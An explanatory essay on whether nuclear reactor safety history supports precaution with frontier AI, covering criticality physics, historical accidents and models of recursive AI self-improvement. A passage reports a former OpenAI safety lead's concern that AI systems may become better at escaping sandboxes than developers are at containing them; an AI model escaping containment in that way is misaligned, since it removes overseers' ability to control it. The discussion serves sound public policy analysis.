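# Does the nuclear safety record support precaution with AI?

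## What the comparison between reactors and AI claims

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting atoms, usually to raise steam and generate electricity. Utilities have run reactors since the 1950s, and a little over 400 now supply about a tenth of the world's electricity. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026, these systems write software, carry out research tasks and act on computer networks with little supervision. People compare these very different technologies because both promise large benefits and could cause very large harm, and because the nuclear industry has about eighty years of experience against which to check its judgments about its own dangers.

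Advocates of caution with AI point to the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and to the engineers who had warned that something similar could happen. Their opponents point to the reactors that were never built and the coal that power stations burned instead.

The cautious reading contains three claims that usually appear together. The first is that AI development has a critical point, beyond which it behaves differently. The second is that specialists can see the danger before an accident has shown it to everyone else. The third is that society should therefore act before the accident. A person can accept any of these claims and reject the others. For example, an engineer may doubt that AI has a critical point and still want inspections, while an economist may accept that the danger exists but think that the restrictions would cost more than they save.

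### How a reactor works and how it fails

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two lighter nuclei, a process called fission. This releases heat and two or three neutrons, each of which can split another nucleus, creating a chain reaction. Many neutrons cause no further fission because they leak out of the fuel or another material absorbs them. Engineers therefore use the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. A thousand fissions lead to 990 and then 980 if k is 0.99, so the reaction dies out, but they lead to 1,010 and then 1,020 if k is 1.01, so it grows.

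At k = 1 the reaction just sustains itself. This state is called criticality and, despite its name, is normal for a running power reactor. Operators raise the power by letting k rise slightly above 1, often by withdrawing control rods, which absorb neutrons. They then bring k back to 1 to hold the power steady.

How fast the reaction grows also depends on the time between one fission and the next. More than 99% of the neutrons are prompt, meaning they appear at the instant of fission. In a water-cooled reactor, they cause the next fission within about a ten-thousandth of a second. If all neutrons were prompt, the power of a reactor with k at 1.001 would grow about 22,000-fold in one second, too fast for any operator to control.

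Reactors are slow enough to control because fission fragments emit the remaining 0.65% or so of the neutrons, called delayed neutrons, seconds to a minute late. At k = 1.001, the prompt neutrons by themselves give only 1.001 × 0.9935, or about 0.9945. The chain reaction would die out without the delayed neutrons, so it can grow only as fast as they arrive, and the power takes most of a minute to double. When k reaches about 1.0065, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, because 1.0065 × 0.9935 is almost exactly 1. This state is known as prompt criticality. From there the reaction grows too fast for people to stop, and only physical changes in the core can stop it, such as the heating of the fuel or the destruction of the core itself.

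Reactors can also fail after the control rods have stopped the chain reaction, because the radioactive fragments left by fission keep giving off heat. This decay heat is 6 or 7% of full power at shutdown, a little over 1% an hour later, and roughly half a percent after a day. In a large reactor, which produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a percent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away some twenty tonnes of water every hour. If nothing replaces that water, the fuel overheats, its metal cladding fails, and the fuel eventually melts. Engineers call overheating that melts or breaks up the fuel "core damage"; the popular word is "meltdown". Most power reactors stand inside a containment, a sealed structure designed to hold radioactive material in if the core fails.

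The lasting harm from a meltdown comes from the radioactive material that escapes, not from a nuclear explosion. Weapons designers use uranium that is about 90% uranium-235 and force it together so quickly that the chain reaction runs through dozens of generations in about a millionth of a second, before the material can fly apart. Power-reactor fuel contains only 3 to 5% uranium-235 in most designs, and a core that goes prompt critical destroys itself long before it could release energy on that scale. Steam or hydrogen explosions can still blow open a reactor building.

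### Which critical point?

This physics makes the claim that AI has a critical point harder to state than people who make it tend to acknowledge. A reactor running at steady power is critical. The dangerous threshold is prompt criticality, which is slightly higher, and of the three famous accidents only Chernobyl involved a runaway chain reaction. At Three Mile Island and Fukushima, the chain reaction had already stopped, and decay heat did the damage. Anyone who says that AI has a critical point therefore needs to explain what corresponds to k and what happens when it passes the threshold.

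One candidate is AI research feedback, also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. If each advance leads to more than one further advance of the same size, progress speeds up, much as a chain reaction does when k is above 1. Another candidate is the point at which an AI system becomes better at escaping control than its makers are at controlling it. This resembles the reactor's containment rather than the growth of a chain reaction.

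The threshold may also be one that people agree on rather than discover. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology resulted from political, legal and technical negotiation and was not inherent in the technology. A negotiated threshold can be useful to a regulator, but it does not support the idea that AI will suddenly behave differently after crossing it.

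Histories that work backwards from an accident leave out false alarms, which makes it hard to judge the claim that specialists can see the danger. After an accident, investigators search the files and often find that somebody had warned of it. How informative that warning was depends on how many equally confident warnings were followed by no accident, and on whether a reader at the time could have told them apart.

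### Who makes the comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold the strongest form of all three claims. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they draw on the first reactor and Chernobyl, and call for a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI.

David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California San Diego, wants much less. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), he proposes that AI companies inspect one another. American reactor operators have done this since the Three Mile Island accident, through an institute on whose advisory board he sits. In KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, he said that "there are no perfect mirrors", and his argument does not depend on there being a critical point. It also does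 not show anyone acting in time, since the operators founded their institute after the accident.

The most recent version of the comparison comes from David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He helped draft its preparedness framework (the company's rules for dangerous capabilities) and oversaw the safety reports for twelve launches of frontier models. On 3 October 2026 the Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", which Reuters covered in *'Time for trial and error is over'*, published in The Business Times. Robinson criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear.

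Engadget's headline, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, goes further than Robinson did. He was writing about culture when he said that frontier labs "need to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports", and People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes him as adding that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws". He did give government a role in a radio interview the following week, which appears in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). In that interview, he said he would borrow redundancy from the older industries. In his example, an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly may tick the wrong box, but fail-safes keep the mistake from becoming a disaster. He said AI companies lack that kind of infrastructure and that government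 can "make that an expectation".

In the same interview, Robinson proposed a critical point for containment. Developers test AI systems inside a sandbox, a closed environment, while training them in skills that help them break out of one. Once a system is better at getting out than its developers are at keeping it in, they have to rely on its being inclined to do the right thing. He thinks that such a loss of control is still "a little ways out". Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that in the essay he judges that an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than any single meltdown.

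In a reply printed by The Business Times, OpenAI said it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. The company thus accepts that developers should stop before they reach a dangerous point. The disagreement is over whether OpenAI can tell where that point is, and whether it would stop before reaching it.

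Robinson says the time for trial and error is over, but the two industries he holds up as models, nuclear engineering and aviation, owe much of their discipline to it. Tom's Hardware touches on this in noting that both learned redundancy from disasters. Robinson's advice may still be right, because a newer industry can copy a lesson without repeating the accident that taught it. But the precedent is then one of learning from accidents, and whether anyone in the nuclear industry acted well before an accident is a separate question.

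### Precaution and the opposite lesson

Precaution means restricting an activity because of a plausible serious harm that has not yet been shown to occur. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations environment conference, contains a weak form, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Bronwyn Howell, a regulation scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes a much stronger form in *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell 2024), a conversation with the institute's podcast host. On her account, the principle permits a new technology only if somebody can guarantee that it will do no harm, or can show by tests and tight conditions of release that the harm will stay below a set level. Few technologies could meet the guarantee.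 But the testing requirement is ordinary for medicines, as Howell says, so an objection to the guarantee does not necessarily apply to the testing requirement.

The standard objection to the precautionary principle is that inaction also has risks. Forbidding a drug leaves patients untreated, and forbidding a power station means burning another fuel or going without the electricity. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong form of the principle forbids every option open to a government, including inaction, because each carries some risk of serious harm. The weak form avoids this problem only because it requires governments to weigh the harms of each option.

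Nuclear power is the favourite example of people who object to AI regulation. In his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the investor Marc Andreessen blamed the precautionary principle for preventing the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power and called this a catastrophic mistake. James Pethokoukis, Howell's interviewer, was more guarded. In the spring of 2024, when an American reactor had just come online with no others ready to follow, he said that "you can make an argument regulation played a role". He gave no figures, and the argument depends on the construction and health records.

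A simple inequality shows where the two sides disagree. Let p be the probability of the harm if nobody restricts the activity, H the size of the harm, r the share of that probability the restriction removes, and C the expense of the restriction plus the value of the benefits it delays or prevents. If one weighs only expected gains and losses, the restriction is worthwhile when p × r × H is greater than C.

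Pethokoukis's argument about missing reactors concerns C. Howell's own example, which concerns r, is the early motoring laws that required a man with a flag to walk ahead of each car. This safeguard against runaway horses did little about the actual dangers of cars and taught pedestrians to watch the flag. Howell also argues about p that the 123 incidents of harm from AI that Stanford researchers counted in 2023 are a vanishingly small number compared with the number of uses.

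That count was reasonable evidence about everyday harms in May 2024, two years before the break-ins by AI agents that Robinson cites, but it is poor evidence about a threshold. Nobody could predict what a reactor does when k reaches 1.007 from a list of everything that went wrong while k stayed below 1.006. They could predict it from knowledge of delayed neutrons. Howell's best argument is her reply that nobody has the equivalent knowledge for AI. She says we do not know what some of these systems can do, and so cannot know which harms to guard against. Pethokoukis calls the proposed limits "guesstimates". But the same ignorance worries Robinson, because it leaves p unknown, which does not mean p is small, and r has no better foundation.

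### What researchers have made of the analogy

Most scholarship on nuclear precedents for AI is about matters other than reactors. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from the nuclear domain and sorted them into four groups. Three cover the early control of the atom, strategy between states, and international institutions and treaties. The fourth, which is relatively new, covers domestic safety regulation and compares AI with nuclear power as well as with civil aviation, medicines and finance.

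The works in that group share a central lesson, that developers and regulators should act proactively to prevent harm and should set the categories of risk and the acceptable levels in advance. Wasil and colleagues would put the burden on developers to prove that an activity keeps certain risks below those levels. Hatz describes this burden of proof as a cornerstone of modern nuclear regulation. Several authors want a single outside body with a clear mandate to audit companies or respond to incidents. Others would have private auditors examine a company's governance and security under public oversight, and a public body test the models themselves where safety is at stake.

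Two proposals copy the nuclear industry more closely. Trout draws on nuclear liability law, which often makes a plant's operator liable for an accident, caps that liability and requires insurance or a government indemnity. Ortega draws on incident reporting and recommends that AI developers decide beforehand which events to report. This is useful because a company that decides after an embarrassing event has a reason to leave that event out.

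Hatz calls this group "quite optimistic" about adapting proven frameworks, though the group also sees obstacles. The inner workings of AI systems are opaque, private companies control them, the relevant information is sensitive, and the goal of "safety" may itself be ambiguous. Across all 43 works, the recurring differences from nuclear technology are that AI is software and hard to monitor, that it develops very quickly, that private firms lead it, and that there is no consensus on its risks like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz concludes that the analogy remains valuable despite these differences. It supplies concepts, helps people recognize approaches that will fail, and makes it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike.

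Her method favours that conclusion somewhat. She included only works that use a nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, so she would probably have excluded a writer who studied reactors and concluded that they offer no lessons. She also repeats two cautions from the historical case studies in her sample, that the past offers no direct counterfactuals and that a single case is weak support for a general rule. There is a clearer gap in the works she describes on domestic safety, which discuss how to build for AI what the nuclear industry already has but take for granted that the industry's precautions were worthwhile. She reports none that examines the reactor accidents to establish who had given warning, on what evidence, and what people would have had to give up to act on the warning.

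## Chicago Pile-1, 1942: a critical point calculated in advance

In one early case, physicists worked out where a critical point lay before they reached it. On 2 December 1942, a team under the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi started the first self-sustaining chain reaction in a rackets court beneath the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. Their reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a heap of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium inside. The American government wanted it as a step towards making plutonium for a bomb, and feared that Germany was ahead.

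Fermi had at first thought a chain reaction unlikely. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had conceived of one in 1933, later recalled that in 1939 Fermi called it a remote possibility and, when a colleague asked what he meant by remote, said ten per cent. After less than four years of experiments, Fermi could locate the threshold to within about one layer of bricks.

### Measuring the distance to criticality

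Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), a wartime report that the US Atomic Energy Commission declassified nine years after the experiment, describes the method. Before building the pile, the team measured k in test piles too small to sustain a reaction. They calculated that in a pile so large that no neutrons leaked out, k would be about 1.07 for uranium metal in the best graphite and 1.03 to 1.04 for uranium oxide. The pile could therefore lose only a few per cent of its neutrons to leakage and still sustain a reaction, so it had to be big. The team planned a sphere about 8 metres across, in some 75 layers. They built it inside a tent of balloon cloth so that, if it could not sustain a reaction, they could pump out the air, which absorbs neutrons.

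A pile multiplies neutrons even below criticality. Uranium emits a few neutrons when its nuclei split spontaneously. If this source supplies S neutrons, they lead to kS in the next generation, k²S in the one after, and so on. The total is S × (1 + k + k² + …), which equals S/(1 − k) as long as k is below 1. The pile multiplies the source by 10 at k = 0.9, by 100 at 0.99 and by 1,000 at 0.999.

A count that rises this steeply is hard to extrapolate, so it is easier to use its inverse, which falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001 and reaches zero at k = 1. Anyone who plots the inverse against the size of the pile can extend the line to zero and find the critical size while the pile is still safe.

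Every night the team left an indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured the radioactivity that neutrons had produced in it. The count also rises simply because a pile gets bigger, so Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count. This figure would have stayed constant if the mixture of uranium and graphite, leakage aside, had a k of exactly 1. Instead it fell steadily:

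| Layers built | Foil count per minute | Radius squared ÷ count |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the first two points reaches zero between layers 47 and 48. A line through layers 36 and 45 reaches zero at layer 53, and one through the last two points does so at layer 56, where Fermi placed the critical size. The early estimates erred on the safe side because they predicted criticality too soon. If the curve had bent the other way, they would have predicted it too late.

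The builders stopped at layer 57, some eighteen layers short of the plan, because their advance calculation had been slightly off. Fermi concluded that the test piles had underestimated k by about 0.003 or 0.004, roughly half the margin of 0.0065 between criticality and prompt criticality. Layer 57, roughly one past the critical size, gave k = 1.0006 with all the control strips out. At that rate, about ten more layers would have brought the pile to prompt criticality, though this estimate is rough because the top layers of a sphere get smaller and add less. The team would still have had its control strips, but without the daily measurements, a team that trusted the theory and built to plan could have ended up with a much more dangerous machine.

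Later experimenters had accidents when they misread such measurements or skipped them. At Vinca in Yugoslavia in 1958, a team raised the heavy water in a uranium assembly step by step and waited for the neutron count to level off. Two detectors levelled off only because they had reached their maximum reading, and the team disconnected a third that was giving erratic readings. The power kept rising until somebody smelled ozone. All six people present received large doses of radiation, and one died.

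At the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow in 1971, a supervisor began pumping water into a core with no neutron source in place and no inverse plot, because he thought the core was far from critical. His team had done the calculations for an iron reflector, and he assumed that a beryllium one would behave much the same. The two differed by about 10% in reactivity, far more than the margin to prompt criticality. He and a visiting scientist received severe doses to their feet.

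### The first run

The team controlled the pile with strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. Any one strip could keep k below 1. They inserted several well before the pile reached the critical layer and took them out once a day to check progress. On 2 December they removed all but one, then pulled out the last one.

In the popular account of what followed, the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, which is 14 doublings, or growth by a factor of 16,384. Fermi reported faster growth, with a doubling about every minute. He also gave a relaxation time (the time to grow by a factor of 2.718) of about two minutes, which would mean a doubling roughly every 83 seconds. The duration is uncertain too, because Herbert Anderson, who led one of the building groups, later corrected the time of criticality to 3:36 p.m., as Atomic Archive notes. The factor of 16,384 is therefore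 only an illustration, but at any of these rates people could comfortably follow what the pile was doing.

If all the neutrons had been prompt, the reaction would have grown too fast for the operators to control with the motor-driven regulating rod. In a graphite pile, a neutron takes about 0.001 seconds to cause the next fission, longer than in a water-cooled reactor. At k = 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled about every 1,155 generations (ln 2 ÷ 0.0006), or 1.2 seconds. The 14 doublings would have taken 16 seconds. The rod needed 20 seconds to insert fully, and in that time the reaction could have grown 160,000-fold.

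The textbook chapter *Nuclear Power*, from Macmillan Learning, estimates the effect of delayed neutrons by averaging the 99.35% of neutrons that take 0.001 seconds with the 0.65% that take about 14 seconds. The average generation then lasts 0.092 seconds, and the same 1,155 generations take 106 seconds. This shortcut fails near prompt criticality, but at k = 1.0006 its result is reasonably close to what Fermi measured.

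The pile was easy to run. With one of the control strips a centimetre from its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. The operators could hold the power steady by occasionally moving a rod a centimetre or two, mainly to allow for changes in atmospheric pressure.

### Was it understanding that kept Chicago safe?

In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the pile had almost none of the precautions that people now associate with nuclear safety. It stood inside a major city with no containment around it, and school dropouts waiting for their draft papers had stacked many of the bricks. They argue that it did no harm because Fermi knew the laws that governed it and predicted which movement of the control rod would make the radioactivity climb without levelling off. In their words, "Disaster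 was avoided by understanding, not by safety theater." By their account, inspectors and a handbook would have been little use to a team that did not know how the pile worked. They add that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi modelled a chain reaction.

Fermi's understanding was indispensable. Without the theory, nobody would have known to plot the inverse count or that delayed neutrons would leave time to react. But the contrast between understanding and procedure is exaggerated. The group responsible for the controls wrote, in an appendix to Fermi's report, that their "initial lack of knowledge" of how the pile would behave had led them to prepare a rather elaborate system. If the neutron intensity rose too far, any of three detectors could trigger weights that pulled the safety rods in within about two seconds. According to Fermi, this automatic system ended the first run.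 An eyewitness in a recording on the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Chicago Pile-1* page remembers Fermi pushing the control rod back in himself, but Fermi's report is better evidence because it relies on the trace from an automatic recorder.

The team gave up one precaution, distance from the city. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, had ordered a building outside Chicago for the experiment, but construction fell behind. Waiting for it would have delayed the work during the war, and for all anyone in Chicago knew, Germany might get the bomb first. Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the Chicago laboratory, did not ask the university's president for permission because he thought the president would have to refuse. The Atomic Heritage Foundation reports that the project settled on the rackets court after Fermi gave assurances that an accident was very unlikely, although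 the scientists "could not be sure they could control the reaction". James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, is said to have turned white when he learned of the arrangements. Nobody had asked the people of Chicago whether they accepted the risk, and the estimate of that risk rested largely on Fermi's judgment.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this judgment could have been wrong. Their example is Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test that released three times the expected energy because the designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would stay inert. They think the Chicago gamble may still have been defensible, because its worst outcome was an exclusion zone in one city, not the end of humanity. They argue that without good theory nobody can know how large the gamble is, but they don't claim that good theory makes an experiment safe.

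They also argue that if many scientists expect a lethal explosion, their disagreement about where the threshold lies, and so about exactly when the explosion will happen, should make people more worried rather than reassured. This argument is sound when all the known models of a process contain a threshold, as they do for a chain reaction. It is much weaker when researchers disagree about whether a threshold exists. Whether AI research has a threshold, or any measure comparable to k, is an open question.

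### What happens 0.65% further on

In the same essay, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the margin between a nuclear reactor and a nuclear explosion: "if you go 0.65 percent further, it explodes". Prompt criticality does begin at that point, but an explosion does not necessarily follow.

At Los Alamos in December 1949, an operator testing new control rods lifted two of them together by hand and took a small research reactor just past prompt criticality. The power rose by a factor of 2.718 every 0.16 seconds and then levelled off. Nobody noticed at first, because the staff had turned off every instrument except a thermometer, which showed that the uranium solution had warmed by 25°C. The operator received a small dose, and the reactor was undamaged.

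A reactor can survive this because of negative feedback, in which heating lowers k. As Macmillan Learning explains, many reactors use water to slow neutrons to the speeds at which they split uranium-235 most readily. When the water heats up, it becomes less dense and slows fewer neutrons, so k falls. Engineers can therefore reply that delayed neutrons make the margin manageable in normal running and that negative feedback limits the damage if someone crosses it. Whether this is true depends on the design and on how far past the margin the reactor goes.

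Engineers at the National Reactor Testing Station in Idaho tested this deliberately with BORAX-I, a small water-cooled reactor. It had survived a series of controlled excursions past prompt criticality, and on 22 July 1954 they ran a larger one as its final test. They ejected a control rod quickly enough to raise k to about 1.04, six times the margin. Based on the earlier runs, they expected the excursion to release 80 megajoules and melt about 4% of the fuel plates. It released 135 megajoules and caused extensive melting and a steam explosion that burst the reactor tank and threw a one-tonne control mechanism about 30 feet into the air.

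The energy was equivalent to about 70 pounds of high explosive, and the chain reaction ended before the steam explosion wrecked the reactor, so "nuclear explosion" is the wrong term. But the engineers underestimated the energy by 40% even though they knew the physics of the chain reaction well.

In 1962, engineers at the same site made a closely related error with a similar core. The chain reaction rose and shut itself down almost exactly as they had predicted. About 15 milliseconds later, molten fuel met the water, and a violent pressure surge that they had been unable to predict destroyed the core. Earlier tests had given no sign that extrapolating a little further would fail.

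SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho, had an accident of this kind on the night of 3 January 1961, while three men stood on top of it reassembling the drives for its control rods. The best evidence is that one of them pulled the central rod out by hand as fast as he could. The reactor was designed to produce 3 megawatts, but its power reached about 20,000 megawatts before expansion and steam stopped the chain reaction. The water slammed upwards and lifted the whole vessel about 9 feet. Two men died at once and the third two hours later. Whether the explosion was steam or nuclear made no difference to them, and in this respect Yudkowsky and Soares are nearer the truth than a purely technical correction would suggest.

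A reactor can also destroy itself without reaching prompt criticality. At Chalk River in Canada in December 1952, operator errors and equipment failures let the power of the NRX research reactor climb, though k stayed below that threshold. The power seemed about to level off at a tolerable 20 megawatts when the cooling water began to boil. In this design the cooling water absorbed neutrons, so losing it raised k. The power climbed to between 60 and 90 megawatts, and by the time the reactor shut down, the core was beyond repair. The Soviet design that failed at Chernobyl had a similar positive feedback on a much larger scale. Whether rising power raises or lowers k therefore matters to an engineer as much as where the threshold lies.

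### People who knew the physics

On the evening of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian, a young physicist at Los Alamos, was working alone, stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium core. The bricks reflect escaping neutrons back into the metal, and he wanted to see how few would make the core critical. Plutonium emits only about half as many delayed neutrons as uranium-235, which leaves a narrower margin between a controllable chain reaction and a runaway one. As he held the last brick over the core, the neutron counters showed that it would take the assembly past criticality. He understood the warning and drew his hand back, but the brick slipped and fell into the middle of the pile, exposing him to radiation that killed him 28 days later.

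Nine months later, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues how to bring the same core close to criticality by lowering a beryllium shell over it. One edge of the shell was resting on the tip of a screwdriver when the shell dropped. Slotin received about 2,100 rem, several times a lethal dose, and died after nine days; the seven others in the room survived the immediate effects. He had belonged to the group that built the controls for Chicago Pile-1 and knew why the pile had automatic safety rods, yet he relied on a screwdriver to keep the shell from closing over the core.

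Experts were still failing in this way half a century later. In 1997 an experienced experimenter at Sarov, the Russian weapons laboratory, was rebuilding an assembly from a 1972 logbook. He copied the outer diameter of a copper reflector as 265 millimetres instead of 205. Working alone and without the required paperwork, he built the lower half too thick, then dropped a piece of the upper half onto it and died within three days.

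*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), written by a joint American and Russian team, lists 60 accidents in which a chain reaction started or grew unintentionally. Of these, 38 happened in research reactors and experiments and 22 in plants that processed uranium or plutonium. The list leaves out large power reactors, so it does not include Chernobyl.

Among the 22 plant accidents, McLaughlin and colleagues found none caused by a specialist's faulty calculation and none that involved new physics. Human error was the main cause of every accident, always in combination with other causes. At the Mayak plant in the Soviet Union in 1965, a worker telephoned the laboratory for the uranium content of batch 1726 and was mistakenly given the figure for batch 1826. He wrote down 0.32% instead of the correct 44%. The next day an operator loaded seven times the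 permitted amount into a vessel, which went critical eleven times before an engineer stopped it by dropping in a ball of cadmium foil. Nobody was seriously hurt.

This evidence counts against the view that understanding is enough to ensure safety, but it bears less on whether understanding is necessary. Physicists already knew how the material in the plants behaved. In the experiments, however, ignorance of the physics did contribute to accidents, as with the beryllium reflector in Moscow. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly say that AI developers resemble the experimenters, but with far less theory.

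The plants did become safer. Around 1960, the Soviet Union and the United States each had about one such accident a year, and from the mid-1960s the rate fell to about one in ten years. McLaughlin and colleagues credit management attention, staff who specialised in the hazard, written standards, and vessels so narrow that too many neutrons escape for a chain reaction to start. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) gives a similar list and dates the last reported accident anywhere to 1999. Neither source shows how much each measure contributed, but most of them are the rules and inspections that the Chicago story seems to make unnecessary. A supervisor who knew nothing about neutrons could enforce a limit on the width of a tank once an expert had set it.

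The knowledge needed to set such limits was available long before the plants made full use of it. Before the first accident at the Soviet plants in 1953, nearly all their process vessels had unsafe shapes, because wide tanks allowed higher production. By 1968, after about a dozen accidents, the plants had replaced more than 95% of those vessels.

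## AI research that speeds up AI research: is there a critical point?

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine able to outdo any person at intellectual work would design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He was describing a feedback loop, but feedback loops can fade, as the chain reactions in Fermi's half-built pile did. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about AI research: "Positive feedback does not imply runaway growth."

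Whether AI research has a critical point depends on how much further progress each piece of progress brings about. As a toy example, suppose that one unit of progress in AI helps researchers make r more units in the next round, r² in the round after that, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − r), the same sum that described the neutron count in Chicago. One unit eventually becomes 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. When r is 1.1, the formula no longer applies because the sum grows without limit. Its first ten terms add up to 16 and its first twenty to 57. Real research would not keep r constant, but the example shows why people look for a threshold at 1.

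### A counterpart to k

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines the closest counterpart to k, the recursive reproduction number R = χa/σ. Here a is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if developers could use all of it. They usually can't, because somebody has to run the experiments, check the results and build the useful ones into the next system, so χ is the fraction they can use. The rate at which further improvements become harder to find is σ.

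Suppose, with invented numbers, that an improvement could make later research 10% more productive, that only half of that gain is realized, and that the next improvement of the same size is 4% harder. R is then 0.10 × 0.5 ÷ 0.04, or 1.25. The realized gain more than offsets the added difficulty, so the next improvement comes a little sooner and the gains compound. If the next improvement is 6% harder, R is about 0.83 and the boost fades over successive rounds.

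A reactor at k = 1 holds its power steady, but at R = 1 AI would keep improving. Burtsev measures capability by how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale, so at R = 1 that cost would fall by the same percentage every year even if nobody added researchers or chips. Below 1, AI can still improve very quickly as long as companies keep adding both. In his basic model, extra money and staff raise the rate of gains and the rate at which further gains get harder by the same proportion, which leaves R unchanged. A steep curve of AI progress therefore doesn't show whether R is above or below 1.

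Burtsev ran the model with several strengths of feedback. He scaled time in the model so that without feedback AI would reach broad competence (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) after 24 years, roughly when surveyed experts expect it, and a much higher level (artificial superintelligence, or ASI) after 96 years. The peak values of R below follow from his formula.

| Peak value of R | Years to AGI | Further years from AGI to ASI |
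|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback far below the threshold still brings ASI forward by 22 years. The equations don't jump when R reaches 1, so a run that peaked at 0.99 would give much the same dates as the one that peaked at 1.06. In the runs that pass 1, R later falls back below it, because Burtsev assumes that any one approach to AI has a limit and that progress gets harder near it. A new approach could raise the limit and start another episode. He chose the feedback strengths to show different kinds of behaviour and says no direct measurements constrain them, so the years in the table are not forecasts.

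His result for several developers matters more in practice, because it means a regulator who measured each company separately could find every one of them below 1 and miss that the industry as a whole was above it. Imagine two companies in which each improvement leads to 0.7 further improvements at the same company and, through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs, another 0.4 at the rival. Each company alone is well below the threshold, but together they are above it, because each improvement leads to 1.1 more across the two. Similarly, two pieces of fissile material that are each too small to sustain a chain reaction may sustain one when placed side by side, because each catches neutrons that the other loses.

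In Burtsev's illustrative runs, an open network of three developers, none of which has an R above 1 on its own, goes from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years. Three secretive laboratories, one of them with an R of exactly 1, take 6.1 years even though he gives them more research effort. The model leaves out other benefits of openness, so these results don't support secrecy in general. But sharing research can affect R in cases where spending less does not.

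### How long one round takes

Economists have found a similar threshold in models of growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the economy as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. In their model, higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, which the paper defines as faster than exponential, if these two feedback effects together outweigh diminishing returns.

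In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) restate this condition as a test on a table of numbers. Each entry measures how strongly one input, such as algorithms, data or training chips, speeds up the growth of another. Explosive growth requires the table's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of its overall amplification, to exceed 1. Burtsev applies nearly the same calculation to companies.

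Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, growth becomes infinite within six years once AI has fully automated software research and does 5% of the research in other sectors. No company has reached full automation, so the six years have not started. With bottlenecks, the result holds only if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord objects to the idea that growth could become infinite in a finite time. Most growth models use continuous equations, in which every improvement starts helping at once. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of one round of this work the "generation time", a term from nuclear physics and epidemiology. If rounds have a fixed length, only a finite number fit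 into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can then outpace every exponential, but it cannot become infinite by a particular date.

Progress could become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds of research shrank towards zero quickly enough. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose computers do the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year and the third half a year. If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord thinks that real rounds would reach some minimum length long before then, after which progress would be exponential, though much faster than today's, and would finally level off. He doubts that anybody in the field expects infinite progress, so his argument does little to reassure people who worry about a few years of very fast progress.

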